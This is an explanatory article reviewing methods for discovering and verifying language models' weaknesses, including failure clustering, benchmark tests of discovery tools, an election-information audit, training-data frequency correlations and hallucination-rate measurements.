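EvalTree groups prompts by skill, and ErrorMap groups wrong answers by type of mistake. ProbeLLM uses both kinds of information. GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the reference answer, and ProbeLLM makes a single embedding from the question and this description. Two questions about databases can therefore fall into different groups if the model failed them in different ways. The clustering algorithm leaves out failures that do not resemble enough others. For the five models with published figures, it left out between 32% and 51% of failures.

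One of the resulting groups concerns database design. A model was asked to plan a public library database without redundant entries. It correctly created a separate table of authors but also kept an author column in the table of books, so a librarian correcting an author's name would have to change it in both places.

ProbeLLM also looks for nearby successes, because failures alone do not show where the difficulty ends. It selects a few typical failures from the centre of a group of failures and several from its edge. It then pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the model answered correctly. A language model reads the selected failures and the paired successes, and writes a description of the weakness. For example, if the tested model could design a database for a shop's customers but not one for a library, that would suggest a problem with books that can have several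 authors, rather than with databases in general. For very small groups, the program uses only the failures.

The groups made sense to people. When annotators saw four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time. They also gave the descriptions average ratings of 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness.

These checks do not measure how often the model fails on other prompts that fit a description. Each group contains only failures, and the grouping depends partly on the model's answers, so the description combines a prompt category with an error type. To measure the error rate, a researcher would need to write new prompts from the description and count both correct and wrong answers.

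### What the search found

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 search steps from each of five benchmarks. The search cost less than ten cents per question on average. These are the error rates for six of the models, with GPT-5.2 as the generator:

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | MBPP (programming) | HellaSwag (common sense) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
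|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 71% | 90% | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 65% | 76% | 71% | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68% | 50% | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 46% | 54% | 43% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 43% | 46% | 41% | 43% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 31% | 32% | 46% | 40% |

Newer models generally did better. In a separate comparison on four of the benchmarks, the average error rate was 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 36% for GPT-4.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

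The search also found more varied failures than the original benchmarks did. Llama 3.1 8B's failures on the benchmarks formed four groups, while a similar number of failures from ProbeLLM formed 19. Some of the difference may come from the method, since local search is designed to create closely related questions, which easily form small, tight groups.

Two earlier methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, produced error rates of 35% to 67% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 71% to 90% for ProbeLLM. The comparison with PAIR is loose, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because PAIR is meant to get past models' safety rules rather than to map their weaknesses.

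Other experiments examined parts of the method:

- **Depth.** Questions further from the original benchmark produced more failures on four of the five benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, the rate dipped slightly at the fourth level.
- **Tools.** Questions written with web search or Python exposed more failures than simple rewording did.
- **Mix of searches.** Broad search supplied between 27% and 82% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark, with no consistent relation to the error rate. The program chose the mix in each run, so this does not show how well either search would work alone.
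- **Clustering.** Huang and colleagues varied the settings that control how large and dense a group must be. Pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one setting did so, on average, under 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the model. They call the groups stable, but at the lower end many pairs separated when the settings changed.

Huang and colleagues did not test ProbeLLM without the error descriptions or without the nearby successes. The reasons for including both are clear, but how much each contributes to the results is unknown.

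Error rates varied widely depending on which model generated the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error rate of 31% on questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56% on questions written by Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 32% and 46%. Llama may have written harder questions or supplied more wrong reference answers. The published human checks do not give separate results for each generator, so they cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

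### Why the search rate is not the rate in ordinary use

GPT-5.2's error rate of 29% comes from a search that returns to branches where the model has already failed, regardless of how often people ask such questions. The rate therefore doesn't show how often the model gets users' questions wrong. Nor can the models' rates be compared like scores on a common test, because each model's mistakes lead the search to different questions. For ordinary use, the relevant measure is prevalence, the share of prompts people actually send on which the model fails.

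Suppose a model fails on 40% of prompts in a category that makes up 1% of use, and on 1% of everything else. The prevalence of failure in use is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 1%, or about 1.4%. If a search drew half its prompts from the weak category, the failure rate would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 1%, or 20.5%.

Researchers can correct for this if they know how likely each prompt was to appear in the search and in the population of interest. Kim and colleagues first learn which template values tend to cause failures, then sample those values more often. They estimate the true failure rate by giving each failure a weight:

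estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ f(zᵢ) × P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ)

N is the number of sampled prompts, and f(zᵢ) is 1 if the model fails on prompt zᵢ and 0 otherwise. P is the prompt's probability in the population, and Q is its probability in the search. In the example above, 1,000 searched prompts would produce about 200 failures in the weak category and five elsewhere. Each failure in the weak category would get a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each of the others a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The weighted total is 13.9 failures per 1,000 prompts, which recovers the 1.4%.

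Kim and colleagues needed about 156 times fewer model runs with this method than with uniform sampling to get an equally precise estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on one template. The method also distinguished between models that an ordinary benchmark would rate as nearly perfect. On another template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and a small Qwen mathematics model failed 0.061% of the time.

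The correction does not work for ProbeLLM's published rates, because nobody knows how likely its generator was to write a particular question, or how likely a user is to ask it. Even with known probabilities, rare failures can be missed. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studies a related technique that makes a model's failures artificially common and then reweights them, but reweighting cannot count a failure that never appeared in the sample. Kim and colleagues' estimates also apply only if every version of a template is equally likely, and people do not choose their questions that way.

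### An audit of voting questions

Another approach is to choose a category in advance and test models on questions people are likely to ask, whether or not those questions cause failures. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned such an audit of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The testers copied their prompts word for word from Google's top autocomplete suggestions.

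Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample contained a wrong or outdated factual claim. In 5.9% of answers, the problem could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each product supplied an equal share of the answers, the other four would average about 7%. The overall rate of 14% is far below Claude's rate and about twice the estimated average for those four, so a user deciding whether to check an answer needs the rate for the particular product.

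The audit also compared responses to the same questions in English and Spanish, in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The products refused to answer, returned an error or gave no answer for 32% of the Spanish voting questions, compared with 14% of the English ones. Because the questions matched, differences in subject cannot explain the gap.

These rates are closer to ordinary use than ProbeLLM's, but they are not exact measures of prevalence. People may phrase a question differently to a chatbot than to a search engine, and the audit covered 63 closely contested races rather than the whole country. The rates also depend on what counts as a failure. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated, a standard that counts omissions as well as false statements. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing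 Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) covers a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. In Gardner's audit, only 5.1% of answers across all types of question contained a clear factual error. The two tests used different questions and products, so the gap does not show that chatbots became more accurate in the months between them.

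## Testing the discovery methods against known failures

A plausible weakness profile can still be wrong. It may list a category that the model handles well, leave out other weaknesses, or describe a weakness in a way that doesn't match the prompts that cause the failures. To check for these errors, researchers test whether a method finds failures they already know about. They identify some of these failures from labels that people gave the questions in advance, and create others themselves.

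In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a large test of this kind for models that classify images and brain recordings. They altered the training data so that a model would do badly on a chosen category, either by making the category rare, mislabelling part of it, or adding a misleading clue. A real example of such a clue is the chest drain, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. Models trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays have relied on the drains, and so missed patients who did not have one yet.

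Across 1,235 tests, the researchers' own method, also called Domino, found the chosen category 36% of the time. Earlier methods found it at most 23% of the time. With success rates this low, a report that lists no failures is poor evidence that a model has no weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give a false sense of security.

### Recovering categories that people had labelled

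Stringham and colleagues used existing labels from two datasets. MathCAMPS has 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by 49 curriculum skills, such as solving linear equations in one variable. The mathematics and health questions they took from MMLU are sorted by subject. The researchers counted a label as a known weakness if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one in three questions with that label wrong.

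Several labels passed this cutoff. In MathCAMPS, five weak skills contained 37.6% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors, and one contained 11.2% of GPT-4o's. In MMLU, two health subjects contained 36.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors on health questions, and every mathematics subject passed the cutoff. The researchers left out one MathCAMPS skill with an accuracy of zero because its extreme error ratio would have skewed the analysis, although it would be an obvious skill to warn users about.

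The errors therefore do gather in categories that a person could name. The researchers next tested whether four methods could find these categories without seeing the labels:

- Direct gives GPT-4o all the questions that the tested model got wrong and prompts it to describe what they have in common.
- D5 gives GPT-4o both the wrongly and the correctly answered questions and prompts it to describe the difference.
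- IntegrAI uses embeddings to find clusters of questions with many errors. A language model describes each cluster, then revises the description after seeing questions that fit it but lie outside the cluster.
- Mapper Graphs builds small overlapping clusters and merges neighbouring ones as long as this raises the product of coverage and error ratio. GPT-4o then describes the result.

An LLM judge, o3-mini, compared every description with every known category and rated each match from 1 to 5. The method's score was the average of each known category's highest rating. For example, if a model had two known failure categories and their highest ratings were 4 and 3, the method would score 3.5.

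The judge's instructions illustrate the scale with a category about adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing fractions. "Solving problems with fractions" is rated 3 because it does not mention the operations, and "Working with number operations" is rated 2 because it does not mention fractions. After reading a sample, Stringham and colleagues concluded that a description rated 4 is generally detailed enough to teach to users, while one rated 3 often lacks something important and can mislead.

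| Tested model and questions | Known weaknesses | Direct | D5 | Mapper Graphs | IntegrAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | not tested | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 3.13 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.62 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.67 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.00 | 3.05 |
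| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 4.53 | 2.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 1.67 | 2.67 |

The simple Direct prompt often scored close to 4 and beat IntegrAI in five of the seven rows. For abstract algebra, one of the Direct prompt's descriptions mentioned "field extensions, eigenvectors, or cyclic groups", which a student would recognise. IntegrAI's description referred to "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which could fit almost any hard question.

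The researchers also tried giving each method the tested model's written reasoning. This produced IntegrAI's best score, 3.25 on the errors of Claude 3 Opus, but lowered Direct's score on the same errors from 3.92 to 3.00. In some cases where the reasoning lowered the score, the descriptions shifted from mathematical topics to general remarks about difficulty or the number of steps.

The highest scores in the table are for MMLU mathematics, an easy case because all five subjects were weak. A method could score well there by listing the topics of the questions, without telling weak subjects from strong ones. MathCAMPS is a better test because only a few of its 49 skills were weak. Direct's scores on it ranged from 2.86 to 3.92.

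The judge seems reliable. Its ratings for Direct's descriptions differed from a person's by an average of only 0.051 points. Weighted kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance, penalises large disagreements more heavily, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Here it was 0.74 or 0.84, depending on the weighting.

The test's design also gives reasons to doubt the results. The scores measure only recall, so reporting false weaknesses doesn't lower a method's score. The researchers set D5 and IntegrAI to look for as many weaknesses as the labels contained, a number that someone testing a new model would not know. They also averaged three runs of the judge rather than of each method, so rerunning the methods could change the smaller differences in the table.

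All the tested models date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o had only one skill above the cutoff, and today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. Repeating the test on them would require harder questions or a lower cutoff, which Stringham and colleagues suggest for highly accurate models.

### Counting false reports as well

Zeng and colleagues did penalise false reports when they tested EvalTree on a simulated model with ten planted weaknesses. The model solved each problem with probability

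P(correct) = p × dᵐ

where m is the number of planted weaknesses that the problem involves, p is the accuracy on problems that involve none, and d sets how much each weakness hurts. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.2, the model solves 70% of ordinary problems, 14% of those that involve one weakness, and 2.8% of those that involve two. The researchers also ran milder versions, with d at 0.4 and 0.5.

They scored each profile on two measures. Precision takes the problems covered by each reported weakness and gives the average share that involve a planted one. Recall takes the problems in each planted weakness and gives the average share that the profile covers. These are the results for profiles of ten weaknesses on the MATH benchmark, with d at 0.2:

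| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 (combined score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

QualEval would have ranked first on recall alone because it covered nearly every problem with a planted weakness. But its descriptions were so broad that, on average, about two-thirds of the problems under each one involved no planted weakness.

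One planted weakness was the use of Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. EvalTree named the formulas, while TextDiff described the weakness as problems about polynomials and their roots, and QualEval described it as solving several kinds of equations. A user who followed QualEval's description would check many equations that the model could solve.

The test favours EvalTree in one way, because the simulated model's failures depend on the skill a problem requires, and EvalTree also sorts problems by skill. Real models can fail for other reasons, as gpt-oss-20b did when the fraction in a word problem was 2/7. EvalTree's skill phrases leave out such details, so its tree would probably have no group for problems with that fraction.

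Researchers also disagree about what it means to recover a category. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which presents a method for image models, favours scoring each discovered group on its purity, meaning the share of its examples that belong to the known category, over scoring how much of that category it captures. A category such as men with blond hair may contain several problems, such as failures on young men and on men with rosy cheeks, and a developer may want to repair each one separately. But a purity score does not show how much a method missed. A group of ten blond men would score perfectly even if the model failed on a thousand others. The Domino tests have the same limitation, because they scored only the top ten examples in each discovered group.

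### When a group of failures misleads

A group can be pure and well named and still give a false picture of the model. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions about dates wrong, the same rate as on everything else. A clustering algorithm that looks for errors might gather 15 of these questions, including 12 that the model got wrong. A reader would see that the model failed on 80% of the group and wrongly conclude that it is unusually bad at dates, because the algorithm left out 77 of the 80 date questions that the model answered correctly.

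Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues studied how often this happens in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs in which a model was supposed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some groups came from Domino, some came from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and the rest were random selections of the model's mistakes. For each group, the students described a category they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza.

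The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
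| Random mistakes | 35% |
| All groups | 51% |

Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. The students also could not have spotted the misleading groups by how many photographs fitted their descriptions. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Three students saw each group, and all three described the same category for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups.

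These figures come from one image model, so they do not show how often descriptions of language models' weaknesses are wrong. Johnson and colleagues think the tools produce misleading groups because they are designed to find subsets with many errors. The same cause could affect work on language models. IntegrAI looks for such subsets, and ProbeLLM's groups contain only failures. EvalTree is less exposed to this problem because it sorts the questions without using the tested model's answers.

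### Collecting the whole category

The solution is to treat a discovered group as a hypothesis and test it by measuring the model on the full category. This requires finding every prompt in the category, including those the model gets right. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues present SemSlicer, a tool that finds these prompts in existing datasets.

A user enters a category, such as "Muslim", and SemSlicer turns it into a yes-or-no question about whether a text is related to Muslims. SemSlicer can add eight example texts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo. A smaller open model, Flan-T5 XXL, then answers the question for every text in the dataset. SemSlicer doesn't use the tested model's performance to select texts.

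SemSlicer can find texts that a keyword search would miss. In a set of test sentences for hotel reviews, a search for "location" found 6% of the sentences about location. The researchers then read 30% of those sentences and added terms such as "walk" and "near", but the search still found only 65%.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 categories with known members. Its average F1 score was 72% in the best fully automatic version and 76% when a person also edited the instructions. Some of its apparent mistakes were due to missing reference labels. The researchers read 40 texts that SemSlicer seemed to have wrongly included and judged that 24 did belong. In the "christian" category, for example, human annotators had missed comments that mentioned scripture or church.

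Using the reference labels, the researchers found that models for classifying toxicity or sentiment did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 categories. SemSlicer's categories were accurate enough to reveal all seven weaknesses, with one false alarm. Seven is a small sample, though, so a tool that missed one weakness in five would still find all seven about 21% of the time.

Wrongly included texts usually make a weakness look milder than it is. Suppose a model fails on 50% of a category and 20% of everything else. If 30% of the collected texts do not belong to the category, the measured error rate will be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%.

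Reading the collected texts can also show that the description needs to change. One researcher used SemSlicer to collect texts about gender and found that many merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher wanted texts about gender-related power imbalances, and mostly agreed with the results after SemSlicer searched for those. Such revisions are cheap because collecting one category from 6,000 online comments cost up to $1.70 without human editing, compared with an estimated $432 for paid annotators.

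Some categories are hard to express as a question, but a person may recognise their members on sight. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied how few examples such a person would need to label. They trained small classifiers to recognise members of a category from Llama 3.1 8B's internal representation of a text. In the most successful versions, the program repeatedly picks the texts the classifier is least certain about and requests their labels.

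The researchers tested this on a collection of online comments used to study toxicity, using the existing labels instead of asking a person for new ones. For comments in the "disagree" category, the best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 labels, or 2%. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels, about 8%. Classifiers of the simpler type needed only a few hundred labels for "female" and "christian", which often have telltale words, but improved little on "disagree" and "sad" with fewer than 1,000.

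The 2% figure is optimistic because it is the best test result across several configurations, and Zhang and colleagues note that the classifier behind it needs careful tuning, which may require more labels. An accuracy of 85.8% can also be less impressive than it sounds, because if 80% of comments lay outside a category, a program that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. The experiment also measured only whether the classifier recognised members of a category, not whether Llama did badly on them.

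### Checking a suspected weakness

Zhang and colleagues give an example of how a suspicion can begin. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, answered that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong, and both treat the colder city as the more northerly one. The model may be confusing cold with north, but two mistakes are not enough to tell. A researcher could check in four steps:

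1. Describe the category by its prompts alone. Here, it would be questions about which of two cities is further north, where the colder city is actually further south.
2. Collect fresh members without looking at the model's answers. The researcher could draw random pairs of cities from a table of coordinates and temperatures, leaving out the pairs that raised the suspicion. The table would also supply the correct answers.
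3. Measure the error rate again. Suppose the model gets 60 of 200 new questions wrong, or 30%.
4. Compare it with the error rate on near neighbours outside the category. These could be the same questions about pairs in which the colder city really is further north, with similar differences in latitude. Suppose the model gets 16 of 200 wrong, or 8%.

The gap would then be 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 15 to 29, which would support the description. If the model instead got 55 of the 200 neighbouring questions wrong, the problem would probably be comparing latitudes in general, and a warning about cold cities would be too narrow. Testing neighbouring questions is also a way to search for counterexamples, which Johnson and colleagues suggest doing because most tools for testing a hypothesis retrieve examples similar to those that already support it.

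## Comparing accuracy with counts of the training text

Researchers can look for a link between a model's weaknesses and its training text by counting how often an entity, phrase or task appears in that text and comparing the counts with the model's accuracy. If the model is more accurate on frequent items than on rare ones, accuracy is correlated with frequency.

### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

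In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model that has learned to predict the next word of Internet text should favour word sequences that are likely to occur there, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They therefore predicted lower accuracy when the task is rare or the correct output is improbable text. They expected improbable input to lower accuracy too, but by less.

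One of their tests used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message is, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

The size of the shift mattered too. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in Internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English, which is consistent with the prediction.

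A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems step by step before answering. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

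Scores that close to 100% leave little room for a gap, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 sorted them into alphabetical order substantially more accurately than into reverse order. It also still did better when the correct output was likely, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Its accuracy was nearly equal on the rare and common acronym tasks, but it generated far more text while reasoning about the rare one, which is another sign of difficulty.

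No one appears to have published a repeat of these tests on models released in 2025 or 2026. The old error rates probably no longer apply, because current models reason much better and many can run code, which McCoy and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy. Whether the pattern still holds on harder tasks is unknown.

### Counting facts in an open corpus

OpenAI has not published the training data of GPT-4 or o1, so McCoy and colleagues had to rely on how common a task or sentence is in general. General frequency is only a rough guide to what a particular model was trained on, because developers filter their text and may repeat some sources. Counting directly requires an open corpus, which anyone can download and search, so the method only works for models whose developers have released their training text. Most of those models are small.

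Counting mentions of an entity is difficult even with an open corpus. A search for "Buffalo" finds passages about the city, the animal and the Buffalo Bills football team, but misses a sentence that calls the Bills "the team". For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled about 400 million mentions of more than seven million entities throughout English Wikipedia. They used the links that Wikipedia's editors had added and software that works out which entity a name, description or pronoun refers to.

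To check the labels, the researchers compared them with ordinary text searches for 1,000 entities. For 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the type of search, the labels found more correct passages than the search did. When the researchers retrieved many passages per entity, the labels remained at least 97% accurate, while the accuracy of a search that ignored capital letters and included alternative names fell to 27%.

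Gottesman and colleagues then trained 12 models on this text alone, the largest with one billion parameters. They tested the models on PopQA, a set of questions about entities ranging from famous to obscure. Accuracy was 7.4% overall, but 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appear in the same passage.

The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer was the best predictor of accuracy, ahead of the number mentioning either one alone and Wikipedia page views, the usual measure of fame. This makes sense because a model has few chances to learn a famous actor's birthplace if only two of the thousands of passages that mention her also name the town where she was born.

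Larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer ones. That result may not hold for models with far more than a billion parameters. The tests of Gemini 3 Pro described earlier suggest that very large models store most rare facts and mainly have trouble recalling them.

### Separating an entity from its name

A model may answer a question about a person correctly but fail when the question uses a less familiar name for them. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) studies this using Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up an alternative name to the right article. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

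Such failures are common. In a preliminary test, Pythia-12B answered correctly in 7,106 pairs of questions when the question used the title of the Wikipedia article. When the question used the alternative name, the model answered incorrectly in about 40% of those pairs. The reverse also happened, but less often. For example, the model said that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered soccer when the question called him Pepillo II.

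Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models in the main study, but could compare accuracy with word counts for only the ten with open training text. Entity frequency is how often the corpus mentions a person or thing under any name, and name frequency is how often it does so under the exact name in the question. Both correlated positively with accuracy in all ten models. But the two frequencies also rise together, because every mention of "Pelé" as the footballer adds one to both counts, so a simple correlation can't separate their contributions.

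Partial correlation measures the link between entity frequency and accuracy with name frequency held constant. An analyst first fits a straight line that predicts accuracy from name frequency and notes how far each question's actual accuracy lies above or below the line. The analyst then does the same with a line that predicts entity frequency from name frequency. The partial correlation is the correlation between these two sets of differences. It is positive if entities that are mentioned more often than predicted also tend to get more correct answers than predicted.

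The same number can be calculated from three ordinary correlations. With E for entity frequency, N for name frequency and A for accuracy, the formula is:

r(E,A | N) = (r(E,A) − r(N,A) × r(E,N)) / √((1 − r(N,A)²) × (1 − r(E,N)²))

For Pythia-12B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.218 with entity frequency and 0.183 with name frequency. The published results imply that the two frequencies had a correlation of about 0.56 with each other. After controlling for name frequency, the correlation between entity frequency and accuracy is (0.218 − 0.183 × 0.56) / √((1 − 0.183²) × (1 − 0.56²)), or 0.14. After controlling for entity frequency, the correlation between name frequency and accuracy is 0.07. The overlap between the two counts therefore accounts for part of each original correlation, but not all of it.

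The results differ depending on whether the question uses the article's title or another name. These are the partial correlations for four of the ten models:

| Model | Title: entity frequency | Title: name frequency | Other name: entity frequency | Other name: name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OpenSciRef-1.7B | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
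| OLMo 2 1B | 0.182 | −0.069 | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.113 | −0.032 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

When the question uses the entity's title, the frequency of that title adds little or nothing to what the entity's total frequency predicts about accuracy. This suggests that passages using other names also help the model answer. If the model learned about each name separately, only the frequency of the name in the question should matter. When the question uses an alternative name, the frequency of that name and the entity's total frequency usually both matter.

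All these correlations are small. Entity frequency accounts for only about 5% (0.218 squared) of the variation in Pythia-12B's accuracy from question to question. The true link may be stronger, because Nishida and colleagues had to leave out names that their software never found in the corpus. This removed about 86% of the combinations of name and fact, probably including many of the rarest. For OLMo 2, they also searched only a tenth of the documents, which makes the counts of rare names less exact.

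The simple correlation between entity frequency and accuracy shows no clear trend with model size that would help predict the results for today's leading models. It falls from 0.205 at one billion parameters to 0.146 at 32 billion in the OLMo 2 family, but rises from 0.175 in the smallest Pythia model to 0.218 in the largest.

### Why a correlation does not establish a cause

Frequent facts also differ from rare ones in other ways that could affect accuracy, such as the kind of question people ask about them. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of questions about which country something is in and 20% of questions about who wrote a film, however often the facts appear in its training text. If country questions make up 80% of the questions about frequent facts but only 20% of those about rare facts, the model will score 52% on frequent facts and 28% on rare ones. Frequency would appear to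 raise accuracy by 24 percentage points even though it has no effect. Comparing frequent and rare facts within each kind of question would show that the model is equally accurate on both.

Fame is harder to control for. People write more quiz questions about famous entities, so the training text may contain the test question along with its answer. More people also check facts about them, so the reference answers may be more reliable. Either could raise a model's score on famous entities even if the number of ordinary mentions made no difference. A partial correlation removes only the influence of measured variables, and Nishida and colleagues held the other frequency constant, but not fame or the kind of question.

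This objection applies less to the ciphers in *Embers of Autoregression*, because shifting letters by 12 places should be no harder than shifting them by 13. But McCoy and colleagues changed only the prompts, and did not train a model on text in which shifts of 12 were more common than shifts of 13.

How and when a fact appears in training may also matter. Gottesman and colleagues found that their largest model sometimes forgot facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned others that had appeared fewer than ten times. Among facts that appeared more than ten times, those the model answered correctly were somewhat more likely to appear with both entities named outright, rather than as "he" or "the 47th president". The researchers warn that such differences in wording, and the point in training at which a fact appears, may distort the apparent effect of frequency.

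Comparisons of whole corpora have similar problems. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models with 3.36 billion parameters on three web corpora. They measured how well each corpus matched a benchmark with a quantity called cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −Σ Q(w) × log P(w)

Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is its share of the corpus. The sum runs over every word in the benchmark, and a lower value means a closer match. On all eight benchmarks in this comparison, the corpus with the closest match produced the most accurate model, and the one with the worst match produced the least accurate. C4, an older corpus that researchers generally consider lower-quality than the other two, produced the most accurate model on the two benchmarks whose vocabulary it matched best.

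A perfect ranking on eight benchmarks is unlikely to be luck, but all eight results come from the same three corpora, which differ in genre and text selection as well as word frequency. Kim, Chung and colleagues therefore describe the link as an association. They then changed the selection of documents within a single corpus and trained new models on the result. Showing that frequency causes the difference in accuracy requires this kind of experiment, in which researchers change how often something appears and keep the rest of the training the same.

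### Guessing and abstaining

When a model can't recall a rare fact, it can either state something false or admit that it doesn't know. Models differ greatly in how often they do each. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions without answer options, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company calculates what it calls the hallucination rate:

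hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either answered wrongly or did not answer. It is a reasonable measure of guessing, although some wrong answers may be falsehoods the model learned rather than guesses.

In autumn 2026, the rate among leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the 59% rate at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting both had rates of 4%, the lowest in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

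Models that know more do not necessarily guess less. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of all the questions, or more than half of the 21% it did not get right. The rate for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, was only 8%.

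The rate can also change without much change in knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's previous model to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. That 51% is not comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%, because Artificial Analysis updated the benchmark in October and removed questions that had become too easy.

Artificial Analysis did not count how often the facts appear in training text, so these results cannot show whether models guess more on rare facts. But they do show why a count alone can't predict how many false statements a user will see. The share of all answers that are wrong is:

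share of wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Suppose two models each answer 30% of questions about some rare kind of fact correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining 70% that a model answers wrongly instead of leaving unanswered. A model with a rate of 59% will answer about 41% of all the questions wrongly, while a model with a rate of 4% will answer about 3% wrongly and leave about 67% unanswered.

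## Training models on altered data

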